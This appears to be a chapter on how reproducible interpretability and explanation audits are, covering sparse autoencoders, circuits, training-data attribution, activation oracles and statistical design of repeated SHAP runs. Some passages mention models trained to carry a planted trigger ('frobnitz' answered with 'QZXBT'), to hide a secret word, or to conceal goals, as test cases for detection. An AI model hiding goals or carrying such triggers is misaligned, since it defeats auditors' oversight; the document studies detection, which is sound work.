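Auditors who examine a language model's internals can get different findings from the same model because their tools involve training, sampling and choices of settings. Suppose a laboratory uses a sparse autoencoder and reports that a feature for deception was active while its model answered a question. An outside auditor who trains another sparse autoencoder on that model may not find the feature. As with SHAP, auditors can test stability by rerunning the tool with new random draws, retraining it if it has a training step, and changing its settings. Most of the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, so it is a better guide to what can vary than to how much it varies in a commercial model.

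### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions, called features, and rebuilds the list from a few of them at a time:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i e_i$$

Here h is the model's list of numbers, b is a constant, eᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. For any one token, almost all the zᵢ are zero. The auditor infers what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

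Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn substantially different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature recurs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 features and used 64 per token. A feature counted as recurring if another autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two.

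On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of them and about 10% in no more than 5%. The features that rarely recurred were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, against 0.44% for the stable ones) and responded more often to letter strings or punctuation than to phrases and concepts. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. This is only partly reassuring for an audit, because a rare hidden behaviour may depend on a feature that is seldom active.

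The unstable features were not simply noise, because those of one autoencoder covered much the same region of the model's activity as those of another, even though individual features failed to recur. Two autoencoders can describe the same region with features that point in different directions, so the features of one don't appear in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

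An auditor could therefore claim that a behaviour involves a certain region of activity even when no single feature for that behaviour recurs. But this may hardly narrow the search, because the region can be large. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over an effective dimension of about 60% of the maximum.

The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. An older autoencoder design had only 0.3% unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 89% for the newer design. Pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often gave a more stable autoencoder with nearly the same reconstruction quality. An auditor with access to the model's activity can similarly train several autoencoders and rely only on features that appear in most of them.

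### Automatic descriptions of features

Researchers usually have a language model describe the features, because 16,384 are too many for people to interpret by hand. The model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on a set of texts. The description's simulation score measures how well the second model predicts the strength of the activity, and its detection score measures how well that model separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

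Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how far these scores depend on the procedure. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. To measure reliability, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

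$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
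|---|---|---|
| The example texts, drawn afresh from the same collection | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

The descriptions remained similar by two standard measures of text similarity even when the scores changed substantially, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The choice of examples affected the scores far more than the wording did, since paraphrasing a description hardly changed its simulation score. Each fresh draw took 10 texts from the 100 that activated the feature most, and produced both a new description and a new score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the description or the test caused the change.

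Detection scores were steadier than simulation scores overall, but mostly when averaged. Across four collections of text, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the scores of individual features varied a great deal. Under fresh draws, the ten best-scoring features in one run overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as would be expected by chance. An auditor who chose the features with the best-scoring descriptions for closer study would often choose different ones if the test were repeated.

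Some of the low figures are expected. For example, a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on a code archive. That cannot explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. The intraclass correlation can also be low because the features all score about the same, even if each score moves only slightly. The high figures for wording may be inflated, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and scored them. An auditor who needs evidence about one particular feature has to redraw the examples and score that feature again, because a stable average over hundreds of features is weak evidence about any one of them.

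### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that is said to carry out a behaviour. To find one, researchers change one connection at a time and measure the effect on the output. Take the prompt "Then, Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Jessica". The researcher also runs a corrupted prompt with other names, copies the signal on one connection from the corrupted run into the normal run, and records how much the preference for "Jessica" changes. For connection e, prompt x and corrupted prompt x′, the score is

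$$S(e,x,x')=Y\bigl(x,M_e(x')\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,M_e(x)\bigr)$$

where Y is the preference for the right answer and Mₑ is the signal on the connection. The researcher averages this score over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

Computing exact scores takes two runs of the model for each connection on each prompt. The usual diagram of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so scoring them all on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers instead estimate the scores from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate.

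*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) compared two ways of scoring how much each connection in GPT-2 small matters, an exact method and a common gradient method. The exact scores varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half their mean. For the gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact scores reflects real differences between prompts, because a connection can matter more for one than for another. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean with exact scores and often 10% or more with the gradient method.

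Errors of about 10% can still change most of a circuit, because each connection is either included or left out. Suppose the software keeps the three highest-scoring of five connections, whose average scores are 0.50, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. In a new sample of prompts, the last four scores become 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. No score changes by more than 0.03, but the circuit now contains the first, fourth and fifth connections instead of the first, second and third. Some methods also drop connections that no longer lead to the output, so losing one connection can remove others.

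Méloux and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, on three simple tasks: completing sentences like the one about Jessica, making verbs agree with their subjects, and naming a year later than a given one. For each combination they tested, they drew 100 samples with replacement from the original prompts and used each sample to search for a circuit. The mean Jaccard overlap between circuits (one minus the Jaccard distance, so identical circuits score 1) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

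Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher mean, 0.799, but the two means cover different combinations. The researchers did not paraphrase the verb task, on which resampling had given some of its best results. The table shows the five combinations that have figures for both methods, along with the results for entirely new sets of prompts of the same kind.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
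|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On a like-for-like basis, the gap between resampling and paraphrasing is wider than the published means suggest. The gap is puzzling because resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new prompts, yet actual new prompts changed the circuits much less. On the names task, the Llama circuits found from resampled prompts also matched the full model less well, giving a different answer on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for those found from new prompts. The experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, perhaps the number of prompts. The figures are good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but they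 don't establish that resampling matters more than paraphrasing.

Circuits with high overlap could still behave differently from the full model. On the verb task, Llama circuits found using new prompts had a mean overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77% of inputs.

Changing the settings had even larger effects. On the later-year task in Llama Instruct, the researchers' reference circuit had 28 connections. When they changed how they replaced the signals, the circuit had 16 connections, all among the original 28. When they also combined the scores by median instead of by sum, the circuit had 10 connections, three of them shared with the reference (an overlap of 0.086). All three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of inputs, so an auditor could not have used this error rate to choose among them.

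Some connections still appear in circuits after most changes to the analysis. The researchers varied several settings and the prompts together in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit, and the most common one appeared in 92%. An auditor can make a stronger claim about a connection that nearly every analysis finds than about any single circuit as a whole.

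### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of repetition to build more stable circuits. The method deletes some of the examples at random, runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. For images, it keeps a component if the evidence shows that it appears in more than 95% of such runs, and rules it out if it appears in fewer than 5%. All other components stay undecided and are left out of the circuit.

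The guarantee covers small changes to the set of examples. In the main image experiments, each run deleted each example with a probability of 60%. If someone replaces one image, 60% of the runs would have deleted that image anyway, so their circuits stay the same. Only the other 40% can change, and a component that appeared in 95% of runs must still appear in at least 55%. In general, a component keeps its majority after r changes as long as

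$$r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}$$

where τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image in a set of 50. It holds with 99.9% confidence, because the software estimates the shares from a limited number of runs.

Anani and colleagues prove something weaker than their claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged. A certified component keeps its majority, so it cannot switch between inside and outside the circuit. But that majority could still fall from 95% to 55%, which would make the component undecided, and a newly certified circuit would then leave it out. The guarantee also does not cover components that were undecided from the start, a retrained model or different settings.

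For GPT-2, the researchers report guarantees against up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. These guarantees require deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. A connection can then reach the required share of runs only if the software also selects it when no prompts remain. The practical meaning of the guarantee therefore depends on how the software handles those empty runs.

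The researchers also repeated the whole certification 40 times with new seeds on 100 classes of photographs, and the mean overlap was 0.973. This is much higher than the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, but the two tests varied different things. The new seeds changed only which images the software deleted in its 1,000 runs, while the set of images and the trained network stayed the same. A circuit-finding method with no random step would score exactly 1 on this test, just as SHAP appears perfectly repeatable when nothing in it varies.

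Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and classified images more accurately, but higher accuracy is not always an advantage in an audit. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Circuits that do so much better than the model poorly describe how it handles those photographs. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would have scored 100%.

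### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Training-data attribution is used to identify the training examples that led a model to learn a behaviour. Many methods compare gradients. If training on an example pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on the behaviour itself would, the method attributes the behaviour partly to that example.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested such methods with software called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal deliberately trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it received rewards for the responses it generated. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some responses containing QZXBT earned a bonus. Nautiyal repeated the training with three seeds.

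Nautiyal then generated responses from a saved version of each model and tested whether a gradient method ranked responses containing QZXBT above other responses to the same prompt. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After he corrected for the responses' fluency, the three models scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629. The second model's score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, so the method seemed to work on that model. He then generated new responses from the same saved model and repeated the test with the same method and settings. The score was 0.526 and the interval included 0.5, so the method no longer seemed to work.

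The two scores are more compatible than the two verdicts. The first score's interval implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the second score has a similar standard error, the difference between them is roughly 1.8 times its standard error, so both could be noisy measurements of the same weak effect. Nautiyal's preregistered rules would already have classed the first result as inconclusive, because its interval was 0.152 wide, above the limit of 0.15. An auditor would do better to publish both scores than to choose one verdict.

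Training also varied, with the three models producing QZXBT in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts despite identical settings. In a separate test, the gradient methods picked out the training steps that contained the bonus responses about four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, worked about equally well. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned a lot, regardless of what it was learning.

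A more direct test is to remove the suspected examples and retrain. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the responses that earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points across three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. Few outside auditors could repeat this test on a large model, and any who tried would need the original training responses. Nautiyal had to generate new responses for his ranking test because his logs stored only hashes, short codes that do not reveal the text.

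The study covers one small model and one artificial word. A behaviour such as flattery may be harder to trace because it can appear in many forms and come from many examples.

### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. The auditor runs the target model on a prompt and records its activity at the last ten tokens. The oracle receives a question preceded by ten placeholder tokens. At each placeholder k, the software adds the target's activity hₖ to the oracle's own activity rₖ:

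$$\tilde r_k=r_k+s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of the target's activity. The factor before it rescales that direction to a size the oracle can handle, and s is normally 1. The oracle then generates an answer token by token, like any language model.

A natural language autoencoder also turns activity into text, but its training does not depend on questions with known answers. One model writes a description of the activity, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but does not directly test whether the description is true, so a false detail can remain if the second model can still rebuild the activity.

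Repeating a question is a weak test of an oracle. When an auditor asks the same question twenty times, the recorded activity and the oracle's weights stay the same and only the random choice of words changes, so a systematic error affects every answer. If the oracle gives a wrong word a probability of 80%, about 16 of 20 answers will contain it, and asking 2,000 times would only measure the 80% more precisely. Agreement also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. At a temperature of zero, all twenty answers agree whether they are right or wrong.

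Torrielli and colleagues measured how often agreement accompanied a correct answer. They used copies of a language model trained to hint at a secret word, one of 20, without writing it. They asked each of four oracles, built on open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, 6,000 questions. The oracles named the right word 17% to 65% of the time. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the oracles extracted some information from the activity.

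A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence was useless as a guide to accuracy. In one pair of answers about a model whose secret word was "blue", the stated confidence was 100% for both the right answer and the wrong one. The share of twenty answers that agreed was more informative, at 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This share gave the best calibrated confidence of the methods that allowed free-form answers, and the researchers needed only five known secret words to tune the temperature.

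When the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works better than letting it write freely. Scoring raised accuracy for every oracle, and more than doubled it in the best case. One reason is that an oracle writing freely may give a generic word such as "secret" instead of the hidden word. However, scoring always ranks one of the listed answers first, even if the correct answer is not on the list.

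Most audits lack the known answers that made this calibration possible. Confidence tuned on secret words may not carry over to questions such as whether a model is concealing a goal. Auditing games, in which someone plants the behaviour in advance, can supply known answers closer to that case. The researchers also used known answers to choose which layer to read for three of the four oracles. For the largest Qwen model, reading activity halfway through the network gave 6% accuracy, while reading it three-quarters of the way through gave 41%. An auditor who read the wrong layer could repeat the question many times without discovering the mistake.

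Researchers have proposed activation oracles for auditing models and detecting deception. An auditor compares a confidence score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the model or release it. Torrielli and colleagues point out that a poorly calibrated score puts the threshold in the wrong place, so the auditor may act on confident answers that are wrong or discard useful ones. Karvonen and colleagues, who released two of the four oracles in 2025, named the lack of calibration as a main limitation. An outside auditor therefore has little reason to base a finding on an oracle's answer alone.

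## Planning the repeated runs and reporting them

Before the first run, the auditor has to decide how many models to train, how many times to explain each one, and what result would count as stable. Laboratories and statisticians worked out most of the arithmetic for these decisions decades before SHAP, but some of it depends on conditions that explanations don't meet.

### Borrowing from laboratories and statisticians

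The distinction between repeatability and reproducibility comes from measurement science. In ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, repeatability describes how much results vary when one operator measures the same material again with the same equipment. Reproducibility describes how much they vary when different laboratories do the measuring, and its variance is the repeatability variance plus the variance between laboratories. Under the standard, two repeated measurements should differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations only 5% of the time. If a feature's attribution has a variance of 0.01 between reruns, its standard deviation is 0.1, so a difference above 0.28 between two runs suggests that something other than the usual random draws has changed.

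Factories use gauge studies to find out how much of the variation in their measurements comes from the measuring itself. In a typical study, three operators each measure ten parts two or three times. In an explanation audit, the models correspond to the parts, the audit teams to the operators, and the explanation runs to the repeat measurements. Better explanation software would not remove the differences between retrained models, just as a better gauge would not remove the real differences between parts.

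The comparison with a laboratory fails when people dispute what an explanation should measure. A laboratory that tests water for lead has an agreed definition of the quantity and can buy reference samples with a known concentration. Two audit teams may compare an applicant with different groups, or disagree about whether a feature the model does not use can receive credit, and both may calculate correctly. The variance between their results then includes both error and the difference in what they chose to measure, and the ISO formula cannot separate the two. The teams have to agree on the quantity before they compare results.

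The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, imitates the collection of new data. The analyst draws rows from the dataset with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, then repeats the analysis on it. This is done many times. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* shows how developers can use the bootstrap to check whether a medical model's predictions would change with different training data. It also argues that explaining a model with unstable predictions is futile, but that goes too far for an audit of one deployed model. An auditor can ask what drove the prediction a patient received, even if a retrained model would have predicted something else.

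Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010, runs a feature-selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected most of the time. Auditors can also count how often a feature is selected, but they cannot rely on the method's guarantee, which limits the expected number of mistaken selections. The guarantee treats selecting a feature as a mistake if the feature has no relation to the outcome, but a lender's model may use such a feature, and the auditor wants to find it.

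In 2020 the statisticians Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier proposed a framework based on predictability, computability and stability. A model should predict new data well before anyone interprets it, the computation should be feasible, and the conclusions should hold under reasonable changes to the data, the model and the analyst's choices. The stability principle suits audits because it covers the analyst's choices as well as random draws. Predictability fits less well because Yu and Kumbier use models to learn about the world and can set aside one that predicts badly, while an auditor has to explain the deployed model even if its predictions are poor.

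Machine-learning researchers learned to report results from several training seeds partly because of a 2018 experiment by Peter Henderson and colleagues. They trained one reinforcement-learning algorithm ten times with identical settings, and the average results of two groups of five runs differed significantly. More recently, *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of models that screen for glaucoma, found that some models with competitive average performance varied widely between seeds. A mean and a spread are a reasonable summary of accuracy, but an auditor reporting explanations also has to publish the individual results, because an average explanation may not describe any of the models.

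### Dividing the budget between models and runs

If the claim concerns a training procedure, the auditor can use a nested design: train M models and explain the same case R times on each, with new random draws for every run. Let σ²_M be the variance of a feature's attribution between models and σ²_E its variance between runs on one model. The average over all the runs then has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{MR}$$

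Suppose the variance between models is 0.04 and the variance between runs is 0.01.

| Models | Runs on each | Total runs | Part due to models | Part due to runs | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.0080 | 0.0004 | 0.0084 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.0080 | 0.0002 | 0.0082 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | 0.0042 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |

Doubling the number of models halves the variance, while doubling the runs on each model barely reduces it. The design with 25 models and one run on each is the most precise, but the auditor needs at least two runs on some of the models to separate the variation due to the models from the variation due to the explanation software.

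Cost also matters, because training a model usually takes longer than explaining one case. If training costs c_M and one explanation run costs c_E, the most efficient number of runs per model is

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_E}\cdot\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_M^2}}$$

With the variances above, five explanation runs per model are best if training a model takes 100 times as much compute as one explanation run. If both take the same amount of compute, one run per model is best.

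The variance formula assumes that every run uses a new background sample. Suppose the auditor instead reuses the same five samples for every model, and each sample shifts all the models' attributions by the same amount. The part of the variance due to runs is then 0.01/5 = 0.002, and training more models does not reduce it.

Either retraining or the explanation software can cause more of the variation. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on their two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, German Credit and Diabetes, while the explanation software caused more on their two datasets with about 45,000 rows. They changed one seed at a time instead of testing every combination, so their results don't show whether some trained models are harder to explain consistently than others. For neural networks trained on the small Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, Caraker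 and colleagues used 200 background rows instead of 50, which reduced the share of pairs that the explanation software made unstable from 11% to 4%. Since retraining made 87% of the pairs unstable, that extra precision would add little to an audit of the training procedure.

If the audit concerns one deployed model, the variance between models isn't part of the calculation. The variance of the mean over R runs is σ²_E/R, which is 0.002 for five runs and 0.0004 for 25. Retrained models would only add explanations of systems that did not make the decision.

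### Using a pilot study

The auditor can estimate the two variances from a small pilot before choosing the final numbers. Caraker and colleagues recommend working in stages. The analyst first finds groups of features correlated above 0.5. For tree models, the analyst then runs a quick screen that compares how often one trained model splits on each feature in a group. If the screen flags a pair, the analyst trains five models, or at least 25 if the order is still unclear after five. If the screen flags nothing, Caraker and colleagues consider the explanation of a single model reliable.

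In their own test on the breast cancer data, the screen flagged 49 pairs of features, 46 of which were unstable. But it found only 27% of all the unstable pairs, so the absence of flags is weak evidence of stability.

Twenty-five models are not always enough. Caraker and colleagues tried their procedure on records of credit card customers in Taiwan, in which the bills for six successive months are highly correlated. With 25 models, the average flip rate for correlated pairs was 4%, but one pair of monthly bills still flipped 16% of the time.

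Their formula for the number of models, 2.71 × σ²/Δ², depends on the noise σ and the gap Δ between two features' attributions. They suggest estimating both from five models, but five models give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the gaps are normally distributed, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. So if a pilot estimates that 25 models are needed, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to about 200, even if the auditor knew the gap exactly.

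The formula is also designed only to put the average in the right order 95% of the time, which takes fewer models than producing statistically significant evidence of that order. When the noise is three times the gap, 25 models satisfy the formula, but a test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about 38% of the time. Raising that to two-thirds takes about 52 models. Caraker and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least σ²/(8Δ²) models to tell a tie from a given gap. In this example that limit is just over one model, which is too low to be useful for planning, but it confirms that halving the gap requires four times as many models.

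### What few runs can establish

Suppose the auditor predicts that income will rank above the debt ratio and sees no reversal in n independent runs. If the true reversal rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the reversal rate.

| Independent runs without a reversal | 5 | 10 | 30 | 59 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
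| Highest compatible reversal rate | 45% | 26% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

If no reversals occur in 10 or more runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the reversal rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. For 30 runs, that limit is about 10%, and a single reversal raises it to about 15%. The same calculation applies when the model is retrained for each run, but the rate then describes the training procedure rather than a single model.

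These limits apply only if the auditor predicted the order before the runs. If the auditor takes the order from the runs, it takes six unanimous runs, rather than five, to rule out a coin flip at the 95% level. Five fair coin flips all come out the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so about 3% of the time.

Researchers often compare every run with every other, so five runs produce ten pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each run belongs to four of them. If four runs rank income first and one ranks the debt ratio first, that one run accounts for all four disagreeing pairs. When only these two features ever rank first, the number of disagreeing pairs can only be zero, four or six. "Six of ten pairs disagreed" describes the same result as "three runs ranked income first and two ranked the debt ratio first", but it sounds like more evidence.

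Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs share runs. Their results for Give Me Some Credit cover 90,000 comparisons, but these come from only five background seeds. Having many applicants makes the average more precise for those five seeds, but it does not show how much the result would change with five others.

The auditor should report counts of runs and calculate any margin of error by resampling whole runs instead of pairs of runs. Pairwise measures such as the Jaccard distance are still useful for describing the results.

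### A model stability report

A stability report lets a reader see what the auditor repeated and judge how much the repetition supports the claim. In a hypothetical example, a lender has given an applicant four reasons for refusing a loan, and an auditor checks them against the deployed model, which uses ten features.

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The reasons on the notice (debt ratio, missed payments, credit history and income) were this model's four main reasons for the refusal |
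| Versions | Model file with its checksum, the software packages with their version numbers, and a dated copy of the background data |
| Seeds | Background seeds 1 to 60 |
| Settings | Kernel SHAP with marginal values, explaining the predicted probability of default; all 1,024 groups of features; 400 background rows from last year's applicants |
| What was varied | The choice of background rows, and nothing else |
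| Number of runs | 60 |
| Agreement on the features that matter | Runs with the feature in the top four: debt ratio 59, missed payments 59, credit history 59, income 31, loan length 28 |
| Ties | The runs did not settle whether income or loan length ranks fourth |
| Failed runs | One, with seed 44, which ran out of memory and counts as a disagreement |
| Decision rule, fixed beforehand | Confirm a reason if it appears in the top four in at least 59 of the 60 runs |

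The auditor confirms the first three reasons but not income, and the runs do not show that loan length should replace income. A larger background might settle the question, but the auditor should report that as a second analysis and keep the first result. Under the rule of 59 out of 60, the true rate of missing the top four is probably below 8% for each confirmed reason separately.

The checksum, a short code computed from the model file, lets another team confirm that it has the same model. The auditor should also record the model's prediction in every run, to catch the kind of mismatch that affected some of Hwang and colleagues' neural networks. The seeds let others repeat each run exactly, though preferably someone other than the audited party chooses them.

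The settings belong in the report because a result can be stable across seeds and still depend on a setting. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heat maps for four kinds of model that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Using three seeds, they measured how much the model's output changed when they replaced the highlighted pixels with zeros. When they blurred the pixels instead, the ranking of the four kinds of model reversed.

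Ties need to be reported separately because software usually prints a complete ranking even when there is no real order. Hwang and colleagues' code arranges exact ties in whatever order its sorting routine returns. On their heart-rhythm dataset, each explanation gave only ten of the 278 features a nonzero attribution, so the order of the other 268 was meaningless. For near-ties between correlated features, Caraker and colleagues suggest publishing the flip rate and the group's total attribution, and telling readers to treat the features as "interchangeable contributors". The flip rate and the total are useful, but "interchangeable" can mislead because a particular model may rely on one of the features and hardly use the other.

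Leaving out failed runs can make an explanation look more stable than it is, because a run may fail for reasons connected with its result. For instance, a fit may not converge when two features are hard to separate. An auditor who discards such runs keeps the ones that agree. Counting every failure as a disagreement, as in the example, is strict, but it makes it hard for an auditor to exaggerate stability by dropping runs.

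### Proposed thresholds

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean pairwise Jaccard index (one minus the Jaccard distance) is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their connections. The researchers call this criterion tentative and ask others whose circuits fall short to publish them with caveats. In their own resampling tests, the mean index across all models and tasks was 0.561.

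The same threshold is much too lenient for short lists of features. If two lists of three features differ in one feature, their index is 0.5, so the mean can be 0.8 even when 40% of comparisons produce different lists. In Hwang and colleagues' test on Diabetes, the top three features changed in 30% of comparisons. If only one feature changed each time, the mean index would be 0.85, and the explanation would pass the threshold.

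Another rule, from Hwang and colleagues, treats a feature as part of a stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of five runs. They call the rule illustrative, and five runs are too few to separate stable features from unstable ones. A feature that makes the top three half the time would pass 19% of the time, while one that makes it 80% of the time would fail 26% of the time.

Medical researchers have set thresholds of their own. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports SHAP values for 100 bootstrap samples of 165 children. A feature counted as stable if it met three conditions:

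- It ranked in the top ten in at least 90% of the samples.
- The standard deviation of its average absolute SHAP value was below 30% of the mean.
- Its effect had the same direction in at least 85% of the samples.

All five leading features passed. However, the listed steps do not include retraining the model on each sample, so the test may have varied only the patients whose predictions the researchers explained. The top-ten condition is also hard to meet only when there are many features. With 12 features, a random ranking would put any given feature in the top ten 83% of the time.

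Other medical studies retrain the model. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* describes retraining on 100 bootstrap samples and counting how often each feature reaches the top ten. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* uses 50 models from repeated cross-validation and reports each feature's average rank, the standard deviation of its rank, and how often it reaches the top five. These figures are more informative than a pass or fail. But cross-validation trains its models on overlapping data, and any two models from the same five-way split share three-quarters of their training rows. The 50 models therefore probably agree more than 50 models trained on separate groups of patients would.

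*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends confidence intervals for individual SHAP values without setting a cut-off. An auditor who has to reach a verdict needs a cut-off and can derive it from the consequences of an error. Factories do something similar when they judge a gauge's error against the range of sizes allowed for the part. For example, if a notice lists the top four reasons in no particular order, what the applicant reads changes only when a reason enters or leaves the top four, so the cut-off should apply to membership of that group.

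### How often published studies check stability

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify what 617 later conference papers claimed to do and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The two reviews used different criteria, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. A test of faithfulness also doesn't show that an explanation is stable.

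The most direct evidence on stability comes from cancer research. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* reviews 59 studies that trained models on several kinds of molecular data. Of these, 22 used an explicit attribution or feature-importance method, but only one study tested the stability, fidelity or robustness of its explanations. The review covers only one field, but instability in that field can be severe. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, some molecules that SHAP ranked among the most important after one training run fell below the median after another.

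Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and nine had trouble with unclear parameter choices. The survey is too small to show how common these problems are, but it suggests that some people skip stability checks because they don't know which ones to run.

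### Replication by a second team

A second team can catch errors that the first team would repeat in every run. It can rerun the original code with the recorded seeds to check that the published numbers came from that code, or with new seeds to check that the result did not depend on the original draws. The most demanding test is to write new code from the published description, which can also expose settings the first team forgot to report and mistakes in its software.

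Agreement between two single runs is weak evidence of a stable ranking. Suppose 60% of runs rank income first and 40% rank the debt ratio first. Two teams that each make one run will agree on the top feature 52% of the time. If each team makes 30 runs, they can compare how many rank income first. Counts of 18 and 17 would be consistent with each other, even though neither shows a stable ranking.

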